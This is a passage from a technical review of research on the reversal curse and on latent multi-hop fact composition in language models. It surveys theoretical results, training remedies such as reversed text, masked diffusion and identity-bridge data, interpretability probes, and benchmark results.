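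Their first model is close to the worked example, except that each word uses the same vector as an input and as a possible answer. The score of y after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is the matrix that training adjusts. Sharing the vectors lets a little of the forward training leak into the reverse score, in proportion to the square of the overlap. With random vectors of a thousand numbers, the leak averages about a thousandth of the forward gain. The researchers proved that, for long enough vectors and with high probability,

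L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

where L is the training loss, L_rev is the loss on the missing reverse fact, t is the time spent training, and ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors are long enough. With ε at 0.01, a thousandfold fall in the training loss still leaves the reverse loss at 93 per cent or more of its starting value.

In a one-layer transformer with single-token entities, the probability of the trained direction provably approaches 1, while that of the missing direction never exceeds 1/M, the chance of guessing correctly at random from a vocabulary of M tokens. However, the proof uses a simplified transformer whose prediction depends only on the entity in the prompt and not on the relation. The model therefore could not have learned a rule about inverse relations from any amount of data.

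Zhu, Huang and colleagues also trained 24-layer GPT-2-style transformers on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. Over ten runs, the models did no better than guessing on the missing order. The scores linking one entity to another were large for orders included in training and close to zero for the others. The researchers call this pattern "weight asymmetry". They considered using a symmetric loss instead, but a model trained that way on "John is tall" might also learn to write "tall is John".

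### One entity in two roles

Wang and Sun (2025) found in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that ordinary transformers can learn to reverse facts if each entity is a single item for the model rather than a name made of several tokens. They trained on six pairs of inverse relations. Facts about one group of entities appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn the rule, and facts about a second group appeared in only one. On the missing orders, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking, so 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.81 to 0.975, even for a transformer with one layer.

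This result seems to conflict with the failure of the 24-layer models, which also had single-token entities. The amount of training may explain much of the difference, because Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 entities to teach the rule and trained for three million steps. Their model also scored answers against the same trainable entity vectors it read in questions, so when training on "a then b" moves b's vector, it also changes the model's input when b is in the question. The relative position of the two vectors can then store the fact, and the model could use it to answer a question in either direction. The proofs for the one-layer transformer rule this out by treating the weight between each pair of words as independent.

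Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Standard transformers scored 0.0 per cent on the missing orders, regardless of depth. They attribute this to two weaknesses, which they describe as a form of the binding problem, the question in cognitive science of how a brain combines scattered information into one concept.

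They call the first weakness inconsistency. When "Mary Stone" appears in a transformer's input, the lower layers combine the tokens into a representation of the person. When the model is about to produce the name, the upper layers form another representation of her. Nothing in training makes the two match, so the model does not represent the person in its input and the person it predicts as the same entity. On this account, having two representations of each entity is part of the reason a model has two one-way links.

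The second weakness, entanglement, affects learning. A model can change its representation of a person only through the weights that turn names into representations, and similar names use many of the same weights. If α and β are the activations that two names produce in the last of these layers, and g_a and g_b are the gradients for the two entities, one step changes the representation of a by

Δa = −η‖α‖²g_a − η(α · β)g_b

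The first term is the intended correction. The second is a correction meant for b, which reaches a because the names overlap.

To test these ideas, Wang and Sun trained the model to predict its own lower layers' representation of the answer instead of the answer's tokens, which makes the two versions of an entity match. With this design, known as a joint-embedding predictive architecture, the model could recover missing orders. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.86 in the shallowest version and fell to 0.23 in the deepest. This drop fits their idea that entanglement builds up from layer to layer. Scores rose considerably when they replaced part of the lower layers with a memory layer, which stores each name almost separately. The same memory layer did not help a standard transformer, so inconsistency seems to be the main obstacle.

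The design worked because the researchers knew where in the model the entities would be represented and that each name belonged to one entity. They say the memory layer would get in the way if one entity had several names. The experiment is still good evidence that the one-way link comes from how models learn, and that a transformer can store a fact so that it is available in both directions. A model that has stored "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z" also needs a reversal to get from the sum, 8, back to Z, and the altered model could do this repeatedly in its weights. On large problems of this type, it did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning models from early 2025 that were given all the facts in the prompt.

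### Training on reversed text

The most direct remedy is to change the training text and keep the model the same. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every passage twice, once as written and once backwards. A reversed sentence about Quellia puts the country after its capital, Dorvan, so the ordinary training step strengthens the link from Dorvan to Quellia. The model learns to process the reversed text much like a second language.

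The reversal has to keep names intact, because a model trained on "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" instead of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" learns to produce a name that is no use in normal English. On a task with invented codes for names, models were tested on facts in the order missing from training. Reversing word by word gave 95.8 per cent accuracy when names had two words, but 2.0 per cent when they had five. Reversing the sentence while preserving each name gave 100 per cent in both cases, and standard training gave zero. Cutting the text into random segments and reversing their order also worked, provided the segments could be as long as the names.

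The method also raised accuracy on the two best-known failures. On the biographies of invented people that Allen-Zhu and Li had used, accuracy at finding a full name from all six attributes rose from 0.0 to 99.0 per cent. On a set of invented celebrities, the accuracy of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters rose from 0.0 to 99.0 per cent at giving the name for a description, and from 4.0 to 70.0 per cent at giving the description for a name. These models learned the reverse link from backwards text and used it to answer questions in normal English, so the link was not tied to the format of the training text.

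The biography models trained on reversed text almost never found a person from a birth date alone, apparently because that text always put the name after all the attributes, so the models had learned to produce the name from the whole set. Reversed text also helped only a little with real people. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, then gave them the names of celebrities' parents and asked for the children. Reversed text raised accuracy from 0.9 to 3.6 per cent, or from 3.9 to 10.4 per cent if at least one correct answer in ten attempts counted.

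With random segments, the model averaged 48.8 per cent on nine standard benchmarks, slightly below the 49.4 per cent of a model trained with the same amount of computation on twice as much ordinary text. Wang and Sun object that such methods work around the problem, because the model still does not store the two directions as one unit. The results fit that description, since each link appeared when the training text used it.

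### Filling in blanks

Other researchers have changed what the model predicts. A masked diffusion model learns by filling in blanks. Training hides a random share t of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts the hidden ones from whatever remains on either side. To write, it starts with nothing but blanks and fills them in over several rounds. For LLaDA, a model of this kind with 8 billion parameters, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, give the loss as

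L = −E[(1/t) Σ log p(hidden token | visible text)]

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens and E is the average over passages, values of t and choices of tokens to hide. Since the blanks fall anywhere, the model sometimes predicts b from a and sometimes a from b.

Nie and colleagues compared LLaDA with next-token models at completing poems forwards and backwards. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

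| Model | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion parameters | 48.8 | 42.4 |

LLaDA had the best reverse score and the smallest gap between forward and reverse scores, but the gap is small mostly because its forward score is so low. Its reverse score is only 4.4 points higher than Qwen2.5's. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which presents a stronger successor, acknowledges that LLaDA was weaker overall than models like Qwen2.5. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffusion models also suffer from the reversal curse, despite their training in both directions.

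There is also a puzzle in the success itself. Hiding the first word of "Quellia contains Dorvan" teaches a model to fill the blank in "(blank) contains Dorvan", where the clue comes after the blank. A reverse question puts the clue first, as in "Dorvan belongs to (blank)", and the model has never practised on that arrangement for this fact. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain how the learning can carry over. In a diffusion model with one layer, a visible token B at position j adds this much to the score of answer A at a blank in position i:

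α_ij · Y_A,B

Y_A,B is how strongly B supports A as an answer, and α_ij is the attention from the blank to B. In many current models, word positions affect attention but not the content that attention carries, so Y_A,B is the same whether B comes before or after the blank. Training on one arrangement increases Y_A,B, which also improves prediction in the other arrangement as long as the blank still attends to B.

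Jeon and colleagues tested this with pairs of letters, such as d and D, placed in a row of zeros. During training, d always came before D. In sequences of ten tokens, a one-layer diffusion model filled in d correctly 99.3 per cent of the time in the trained order and 43.1 per cent in the opposite order. A next-token model of similar size scored 99.8 per cent in the trained order and 0.0 per cent in the opposite order.

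The researchers then changed only the method of encoding position. The reverse score fell to 11.5 per cent with a method that mixes position into the content, and rose to 99.8 per cent with one that only adds a distance term to the attention score. This strongly supports the theory within the small model, but the evidence for larger models is less direct. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaDA on parents and children in one order, the probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily but stayed below that of the forward answer. The proofs cover only one layer and do not explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child".

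The shared storage that Jeon and colleagues describe lets one link serve two word orders, which is compatible with a model that stores the two directions separately. In their theory, the entry Y_A,B supports the answer A when B is visible, wherever B stands in the sentence. The link from A to B has its own entry, Y_B,A. Masked training fills both entries because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B, whereas next-token training on "A then B" fills only Y_B,A. The worked example has the same two entries in W.

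A next-token model can get some of the benefits of a diffusion model without a new design. In *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) put a passage with blanks in the prompt and trained the model to write out the passage in full. After this masked fine-tuning, the model, like diffusion models, resisted the reversal curse and could answer questions about new facts without having seen them in several wordings.

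### The Identity Bridge

Reversed text and blanks both give the model direct practice at predicting a from b. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the reverse direction without this practice. They added sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to training data that otherwise contained only forward facts.

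The reason this could help lies in a preference that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, has in models of a certain form. If a weight matrix is the product of two smaller steps, as it is in a transformer's attention heads, training tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's size that favours simple patterns. In a simplified case with one pair, let the columns stand for the entity in the prompt and the rows for the answer, with a first and b second:

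| | Prompt: a | Prompt: b |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: a | 1 | x |
| Answer: b | 1 | 1 |

The forward fact requires the 1 at the bottom left, and the two identity sentences require the other two 1s. The data don't determine x, the reverse link. If x is 0, the nuclear norm is about 2.24, and if x is 1, it falls to 2, the lowest possible value. The simplest matrix that fits the data therefore includes the reverse link. Without the identity sentences, the other two entries would also be free, and the simplest solution would set them and x to 0.

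Ma and colleagues proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer with many pairs. They built the meaning of the relations into the model by making the vector for "wife" the exact opposite of the vector for "husband". They argue that pretraining gives real models something similar.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on facts about 100 invented couples. For a couple such as Alice and Bob, the training data stated that Alice's husband is Bob, that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and that the name of Bob is Bob. No sentence named Bob first and then Alice. When asked who a husband's wife was, the model answered correctly about 50 per cent of the time. It almost never did so when trained only on statements like "Alice's husband is Bob". Results were similar for parents and children.

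The method is fragile. When the plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced the one about the wife of Alice's husband, the model never learned to reverse the relation. It often repeated the name in the question, giving Bob as the wife of Bob. Accuracy was almost 100 per cent when the names were single-token numbers, but only 10 per cent for three-token names. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly during training, and ranged from 12 to 55 per cent across the values tested. The main experiments used the best of those values, so the headline figure reflects a favourable setting.

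Even so, 50 per cent is far above the roughly 1 per cent expected from picking one of the hundred names at random. The model had been trained to produce "Alice", but never in response to "Bob", so it must have recovered the link by combining what it learned from the other sentences. This is hard to reconcile with the strict claim that each direction needs its own training.

### Looking for the two directions inside the model

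Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models that answer both questions to see whether they had joined the two directions or learned each separately. They compared ordinary next-token training with masked language modelling, which was used to train BERT, and with the masked fine-tuning of Pan and colleagues.

They used four benchmarks from earlier studies: Simple Reversal, a large set of relations between invented entities; the comparisons between nonsense words; the invented celebrities; and the nonsense version of the hierarchy of animals and objects. They trained small models from scratch on Simple Reversal. For the other three benchmarks, they fine-tuned BERT-Large (340 million parameters) on the masked objective and Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion) on the other two objectives.

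Models trained on next-token prediction scored near zero on reverse questions, and models trained with either alternative did much better. The researchers then repeated the training without hiding the source entity, which is the answer to a reverse question. They ran this check on the three benchmarks where they could define it cleanly. The table shows percentage accuracy on reverse questions.

| Benchmark | Masked language model | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
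|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The model therefore had to practise predicting the source, and seeing the text on both sides was not enough. For masked fine-tuning on Simple Reversal, any scheme that sometimes hid the source had some success, while the masked language model succeeded reliably only if training sometimes hid the source and the target together.

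Conversely, when the researchers never hid the target during training, a masked model could not produce it even for a forward question, although the target had been in its input throughout. A model can use a word as input many times without learning to output it. In the worked example, this is the difference between the input vector of b and the row of W that produces b.

The successful models learned more than an association between two entities. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that someone judging by behaviour alone could credit the masked model with latent learning.

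Their evidence about storage comes from activity in the MLP layers just before the model answers. For 20 facts, they measured the cosine distance (which depends on the angle between two vectors) between the activity for the forward fact and the activity for its reverse, then averaged the results. If the model used one record for both directions, the activity for a fact and its reverse should have been closer to each other than to the activity for unrelated facts. In both kinds of model they were far apart, and in the masked language model the reverse of a fact was about as distant as an unrelated fact.

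Even if the activity patterns for a fact and its reverse are far apart, a consistent difference might connect them, just as the vectors for "king" and "man" differ in much the same way as those for "queen" and "woman". To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the activity for each reverse fact from that for its forward fact, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from those between two separate facts. With masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from differences between unrelated facts. With the masked language model, it mainly confused reversals with differences between facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that the models had learned two entries per fact, one for each direction, and had no general operation for turning one into the other.

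This work's evidence about behaviour is stronger than its evidence about storage. The collapse to zero appeared on three datasets and with both methods, whereas the distances come from 20 facts in small models. The classifier can find only linear patterns, so it may have missed a nonlinear connection between the two directions. The comparison of the two methods on the language benchmarks is also uncertain, because the researchers used BERT for one and Gemma for the other, and these models differ in size, design and earlier training.

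The place of measurement also affects the result. At the answer position, the model is about to output b for a forward question and a for a reverse one, so its activity would differ somewhat even if both answers came from the same weights. The researchers could have tested the separation more directly by swapping activity between runs, or by editing one direction to see whether the other changed, but they did neither. They also did not examine models like those of Ma and colleagues or the altered transformers of Wang and Sun. Those models are better places to look for a record that both directions share, because they recovered a source that they had never been trained to predict from its target.

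## Combining separately learned facts without written reasoning

A model may know that John Lennon performed the song "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, and still fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, use this prompt as their main example of a two-hop question, which takes two lookups, or hops. The first goes from the song to Lennon, the bridge entity, and the second goes from Lennon to Ono. According to the joining claim, a model can't do both within one pass through its layers.

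The order of the layers matters because the lookup for Lennon's spouse can't start until the model has found Lennon. Suppose a model has 32 layers. At the position of "Imagine", the early layers add information about the song, and by layer 9 the vector there includes a pattern for Lennon. Attention heads copy this pattern to the last position, "is", where it arrives at layer 15. If the memory that links Lennon to Ono is in layer 20, it can now respond. If it is in layer 10, it has already processed the last position, at a point when the vector there contained nothing about Lennon, and the run never returns to layer 10. The same memory would work for "The spouse of John Lennon is", because that prompt supplies the name before the first layer. The two-hop question therefore needs

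layer where Lennon becomes available < layer that links Lennon to Ono

A model that stores the marriage in several layers needs only one copy in the right place.

### Answers that bypass the bridge

A correct answer doesn't show that the model first identified Lennon. Many texts mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so training may have linked the song to her directly. A model can also ignore part of the question and give a popular answer of the right type. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which a model could guess from the actor's name alone.

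Biran and colleagues screened for such shortcuts by removing part of each question. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or to "The spouse of Imagine is", they dropped the question for that model. Yang and colleagues also excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text. Neither check is certain to catch every shortcut, since it is very hard to search all of a large model's training text. Invented facts are safer because no earlier text could have linked the starting entity to the answer, but a model has to learn them through fine-tuning, which may store them differently from facts learned in pretraining.

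### Where the second hop fails

Biran and colleagues studied six open models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they compared two-hop questions it answered correctly with ones it got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately.

Researchers used a method called Patchscopes to find out when the bridge entity, in this case John Lennon, appeared. They took the vector at the end of "Imagine" and inserted it into another prompt, which listed names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ended in a placeholder. If the model then described Lennon, the vector contained him in a form the model could use. This worked for 46 to 75 per cent of the questions the models had answered correctly, depending on the model, and for 41 to 78 per cent of those they had got wrong. So when the models answered wrongly, they had often found the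 bridge entity and failed at a later step. The final answer generally appeared in later layers, at the last position in the prompt. In a Llama 2 model with 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at about layer 8 on average and the answer at about layer 17.

The researchers then took a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the run continue, a procedure they call back-patching. This produced the correct answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position. For these questions, the weights contained the necessary information, but the original run had already passed the layers that could use it.

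The size of this effect is uncertain. A question counted as rescued if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs, so some answers may have been right by luck. The evidence that models resolve the bridge too late on failed questions is also mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later in failed cases, most clearly in Llama 3 8B (layer 11.9 against 8.9), but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. *Hopping Too Late* shows that late resolution can cause failures, but not that it causes most of them. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) has since questioned whether the hops follow the order of the layers.

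### Invented facts in separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine separately learned facts about invented characters. They created 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a city). To give the models practice at combining facts, the training data for 450 pairs included both facts and the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered once directly and once with written steps. For the other 243 pairs, the models saw only the individual facts, in separate documents, and the two-hop questions appeared only in the test. Each question came in 30 wordings.

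The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. All four learned the individual facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without the steps, they scored no better than chance. The researchers also looked for a weaker effect in two of the models by checking whether they gave the correct city a higher probability than a city taken from another question, much as Berglund and colleagues had done for reversed facts. The two probabilities were about the same.

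Layer order alone can't explain this result, because about half of the pairs would have been in a usable order if training had placed the facts in random layers. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order in Llama by training the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into the layers above them, but accuracy stayed at chance. They then tried rewarding the model during training for forming a pattern for "Hay" at layer 10 when it read the two-hop question. The model learned to do this for the questions it was trained on, but not for new ones.

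Accuracy rose above zero when both facts about Russ and Hay were in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs. The shared-document result is weak evidence that the model combined the facts, because "Russ" came before "Showing" in the same text and next-token training could link them directly. Training on separate documents rules out this shortcut. When the facts are in the prompt, attention heads can attend to both, so the model doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

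The best evidence that models can join separately learned facts comes from an experiment that combined newly taught facts with facts the model already knew. Researchers taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 small datasets, the model recalled the new facts more than 99 per cent of the time and answered about 65 per cent of the direct questions about the real entities, such as Scala. Without written steps, it answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions, which required both facts. No text could have linked the invented person to the creator of Scala, so the strict claim that models cannot join separately learned facts without written reasoning is false. However, the model would have answered about 65 per cent of the two-hop questions if it had joined every pair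 of facts it knew.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model fails to combine the facts because the bridge entity plays a different role in each. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an answer, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to start from "Hay" as a word in the text. The birthplace lookup may not respond to the internal pattern that makes the model produce "Hay". Wang and Sun gave much the same explanation for the reversal curse. It might also explain the success with Scala, a name that had appeared in the training data in many contexts and in both roles, but Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference between invented and real facts.

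### Composition after very long training

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) gave a small transformer much more practice at combining facts. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts, and trained the model on every fact individually. They also combined 95 per cent of the facts into two-hop training examples, about seven for each fact, and kept the other 5 per cent out of them.

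After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly but could answer no more than 9.2 per cent of new two-hop questions about the practised facts. With further training, accuracy on these questions slowly rose to nearly 100 per cent, after about 50 times as many steps as it took to fit the data. This kind of late improvement is called grokking. On questions built from the other 5 per cent of facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

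A count of what the model has to store helps to explain the delay. It can memorise every fact and every two-hop example, or it can store facts and join them:

memorising: 40,000 + 7.2 × 38,000 = 313,600 entries

joining: at most 2 × 40,000 = 80,000 entries

Memorising answers is quicker to learn than joining facts, but joining takes less storage, and training with weight decay gradually favours the solution that needs less. If this explanation is right, more two-hop examples per fact should make the model switch to joining earlier, and they did. With 18 examples per fact, the model reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data.

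The factor of two arises because the model stored many facts twice. Wang and colleagues changed the model's activity at different points in the run and found that the lower layers looked up the bridge entity and the upper layers looked up the answer. The upper layers needed their own copy of every fact used for the second hop, but training created a copy only for facts that had served as a second hop in some example. The other facts were stored only in the lower layers. This is storage by task, in the sense of Elhelo and colleagues, and good evidence that the weights hold separate entries for the same fact, at least in a small model trained on symbols.

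The same kind of model did not have this difficulty when Wang and colleagues trained it to say which of two entities had the higher value for some attribute. It learned to do so even for entities it had never seen in a comparison. Looking up one entity's value doesn't depend on looking up the other's, so the model can do both at once in its lower layers and needs only one copy of each fact.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using questions that mixed practised facts with unpractised ones, which the model had seen on their own but never as part of a two-hop example. They also tested a looped model, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the output of the lower layers goes through the same layers again. The table gives accuracy on new two-hop questions.

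| First hop | Second hop | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model could answer correctly when the first fact in the chain was unpractised, but not when the last one was. To find out why an unpractised first fact worked, Zhang and colleagues replaced the pattern for the bridge entity in the middle of a run with the pattern that the same entity produced in a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later it did not, and the change coincided with the rise in accuracy. The model had formed a shared representation of each bridge entity, which its upper layers could use during a run whichever fact it came from, even though the model's weights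 stored the facts separately.

The looped model needs only one copy of each fact, because the layers that hold it run again once the bridge entity is available. Sharing the weights also changed how the model represented the bridge entity. In the standard model, the pattern for the bridge entity at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero to the pattern for the same entity when it appeared in the input. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81. Looped models did less well on sentences built from real facts, with 62 to 79 per cent accuracy when the second hop was unpractised.

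Models also need practice combining facts learned from ordinary prose. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) extended the invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li by giving each person a friend and an enemy. Models trained from scratch correctly answered about 97 per cent of direct questions, such as when someone was born, but only 1 or 2 per cent of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding two-hop statements about some of the people to the pretraining text raised accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people to as much as 78 per cent. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in all nine versions of the experiment.

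The added statements helped only if some of them left out the friend's name. When all of them included it, there was no improvement, presumably because the model could read the name and never had to recall it. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations specific to certain people rather than a general method of joining facts. But their design also allows a narrower conclusion, because people in the unpractised group had friends only within that group. Every test question about them therefore ended with an unpractised fact, the case in which the models of Zhang and colleagues also failed. The models might have answered a question that started from an unpractised person and passed through a practised friend.

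### Two and three hops in recent models

The small models show what training can produce under controlled conditions, but large models are trained on far more text, in which the same entities appear in many roles. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) measured how well large models combine real facts when they have to answer immediately. Many of the questions require finding a number first, which makes shortcuts unlikely. One example is "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + the atomic number of technetium)?" Guessing the most common answer would score less than 5 per cent.

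Some tests added filler, a count from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions and 3.9 per cent of three-hop questions. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Missing facts don't explain these scores, because Claude Opus 4.5, which did slightly worse than Opus 4 on this test, correctly answered 99.7 per cent of the single-hop questions.

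The Gemini scores may be inflated because users can't turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a prompt that discouraged reasoning and marked an answer as wrong if any came back. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10 per cent. Scores also depend on the choice of facts, and Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31 to 52 per cent with a set of better-known facts.

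Filler tokens give the model more positions at which to compute, but they don't let information return to an earlier layer. At every position, attention in a given layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. The gain must therefore come from extra parallel work, such as several attempts at retrieving the same fact, rather than from a longer chain of steps.

In another of Greenblatt's tests, models had to add two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0 per cent of the sums right and Opus 4.5 got 85.7 per cent. When the models also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, their scores fell to 36.0 and 7.3 per cent. As with comparison and composition in the grokked models, recalling two facts at once is fairly easy, but using a result to look up another fact is harder.

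These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 may score higher. In *ImplicitHop* (October 2026), Detkov, Karish and colleagues tested 15 open models, with up to 2.8 trillion parameters and with reasoning turned off. They built chains of real facts and tested a model on a chain only if it had answered each fact correctly on its own. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models completed 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop chains from memory, and at most 12 per cent of chains with four or more hops. *Omanic* (2026) reports a similar gap, with about 60 per cent accuracy on multi-hop questions even when the model had answered every part correctly.

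When the prompt supplied the facts, with invented names and 16 decoy chains mixed in, the same three models completed every two-hop chain and at least 94 per cent of three-hop chains. The large difference at two hops suggests that much of the difficulty lies in retrieving facts from the weights in sequence. But even with the facts in the prompt, accuracy fell sharply as the chains grew, and the best model completed 29 per cent of six-hop chains.

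Other tests show that having the facts in the prompt doesn't always help. Detkov and colleagues gave three models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections. The models could nearly always name a neighbour of a given point, but they named a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. This is harder than following a chain, because the model has to consider several neighbours and exclude points it could reach in one step. In part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), Allen-Zhu used a much simpler task. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The model had to give the birth year of one of those others. After training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters were right about half the time, against 33.3 per cent for guessing, and most of that small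 advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of other text. A model can therefore fail at two hops even when the facts are in the prompt, because it has not learned to chain lookups.

### Evidence scattered across documents

Models sometimes combine many pieces of training text without being asked to. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and a city identified only by a label such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. The researchers then asked the model to name the city, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. It gave the correct name, such as Paris, 56 per cent of the time on average. It also assigned 57 per cent probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, which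 requires a further step from the city to its country.

The researchers found the same ability in four other tasks. Models trained only on inputs and outputs of simple functions could often write the function's definition, such as x + 14. Others estimated a coin's bias from individual flips, or worked out the values of hidden variables from sums. But the function models scored only 6 percentage points above the baseline when they had to apply one learned function to the output of another. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

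In these experiments, fine-tuning worked better than putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, the opposite of what happened with reversed facts. The function models could also find the input from the output, although training had always presented the input first. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because the model can already invert simple functions. It only has to learn which function is being used, whereas its earlier training contained no information about which invented celebrity directed an invented film.

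The name "City 50337" probably helps too. Training on each distance changes how the model processes the name, and the simplest way to fit all the distances is to treat the name much like "Paris", which the model already associates with a country and a cuisine. Treutlein and colleagues tested this idea by removing the names. They trained models on the mixed outputs of two unnamed functions, then asked the models to identify the functions. The models did better than the baseline but poorly overall.

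Wang and colleagues saw similar integration in their small transformer. They withheld the attribute values of some entities and gave only comparisons between those entities and others whose values the model had learned. After long training, the model had inferred most of the missing values, and it compared those entities with each other correctly 99.3 per cent of the time.

*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) proposes an explanation for how models can use a new fact to answer questions they weren't trained on. After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can answer "Japanese" when asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. Fine-tuning changes the weights of certain "informative" components so that they supply Tokyo for John Doe. Upstream components recognise John Doe in the question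 and send the informative components a suitable input, and downstream components turn Tokyo into Japanese. On this account, the model learns the upstream and downstream components, called "extractive structures", during pretraining, and fine-tuning only has to store the new fact in a form they can use.

Feng and colleagues also found that a model can learn a fact in early or late layers, and that the two generalise differently. We would expect this from the argument about layer order. If the model learns John Doe's city in an early layer, later layers can still use it, but if it learns the city just before the answer, no layers remain to get from Tokyo to its language, Japanese. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes two comparable routes for fine-tuned facts. The model can add the information while reading the person's name, or retrieve it at the last position, just before answering. Some facts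 need both routes, while for others either is enough.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) divides facts from pretraining into "active" facts, which a model uses to infer something new, and "inert" facts, which it can recall but doesn't use in this way. The best predictor of whether a fact was active was whether a simple linear method could read it from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. This was a better predictor than the model's ability to recall the fact, even after the researchers controlled for how often the entity appeared in text. A recall test can therefore miss a difference in how a fact is stored.

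### Writing out the bridge

In the successful cases, the new fact comes early in the chain and leads to something the model already represents well, such as Scala, Paris or Tokyo, and that later layers learned to use during pretraining. The failures mostly involve a second fact that appeared in training only on its own, such as Hay's birthplace or an unpractised fact in the grokked transformers. The model would have to look up that fact from an internal result, but it has been trained to look it up only from a word in the text.

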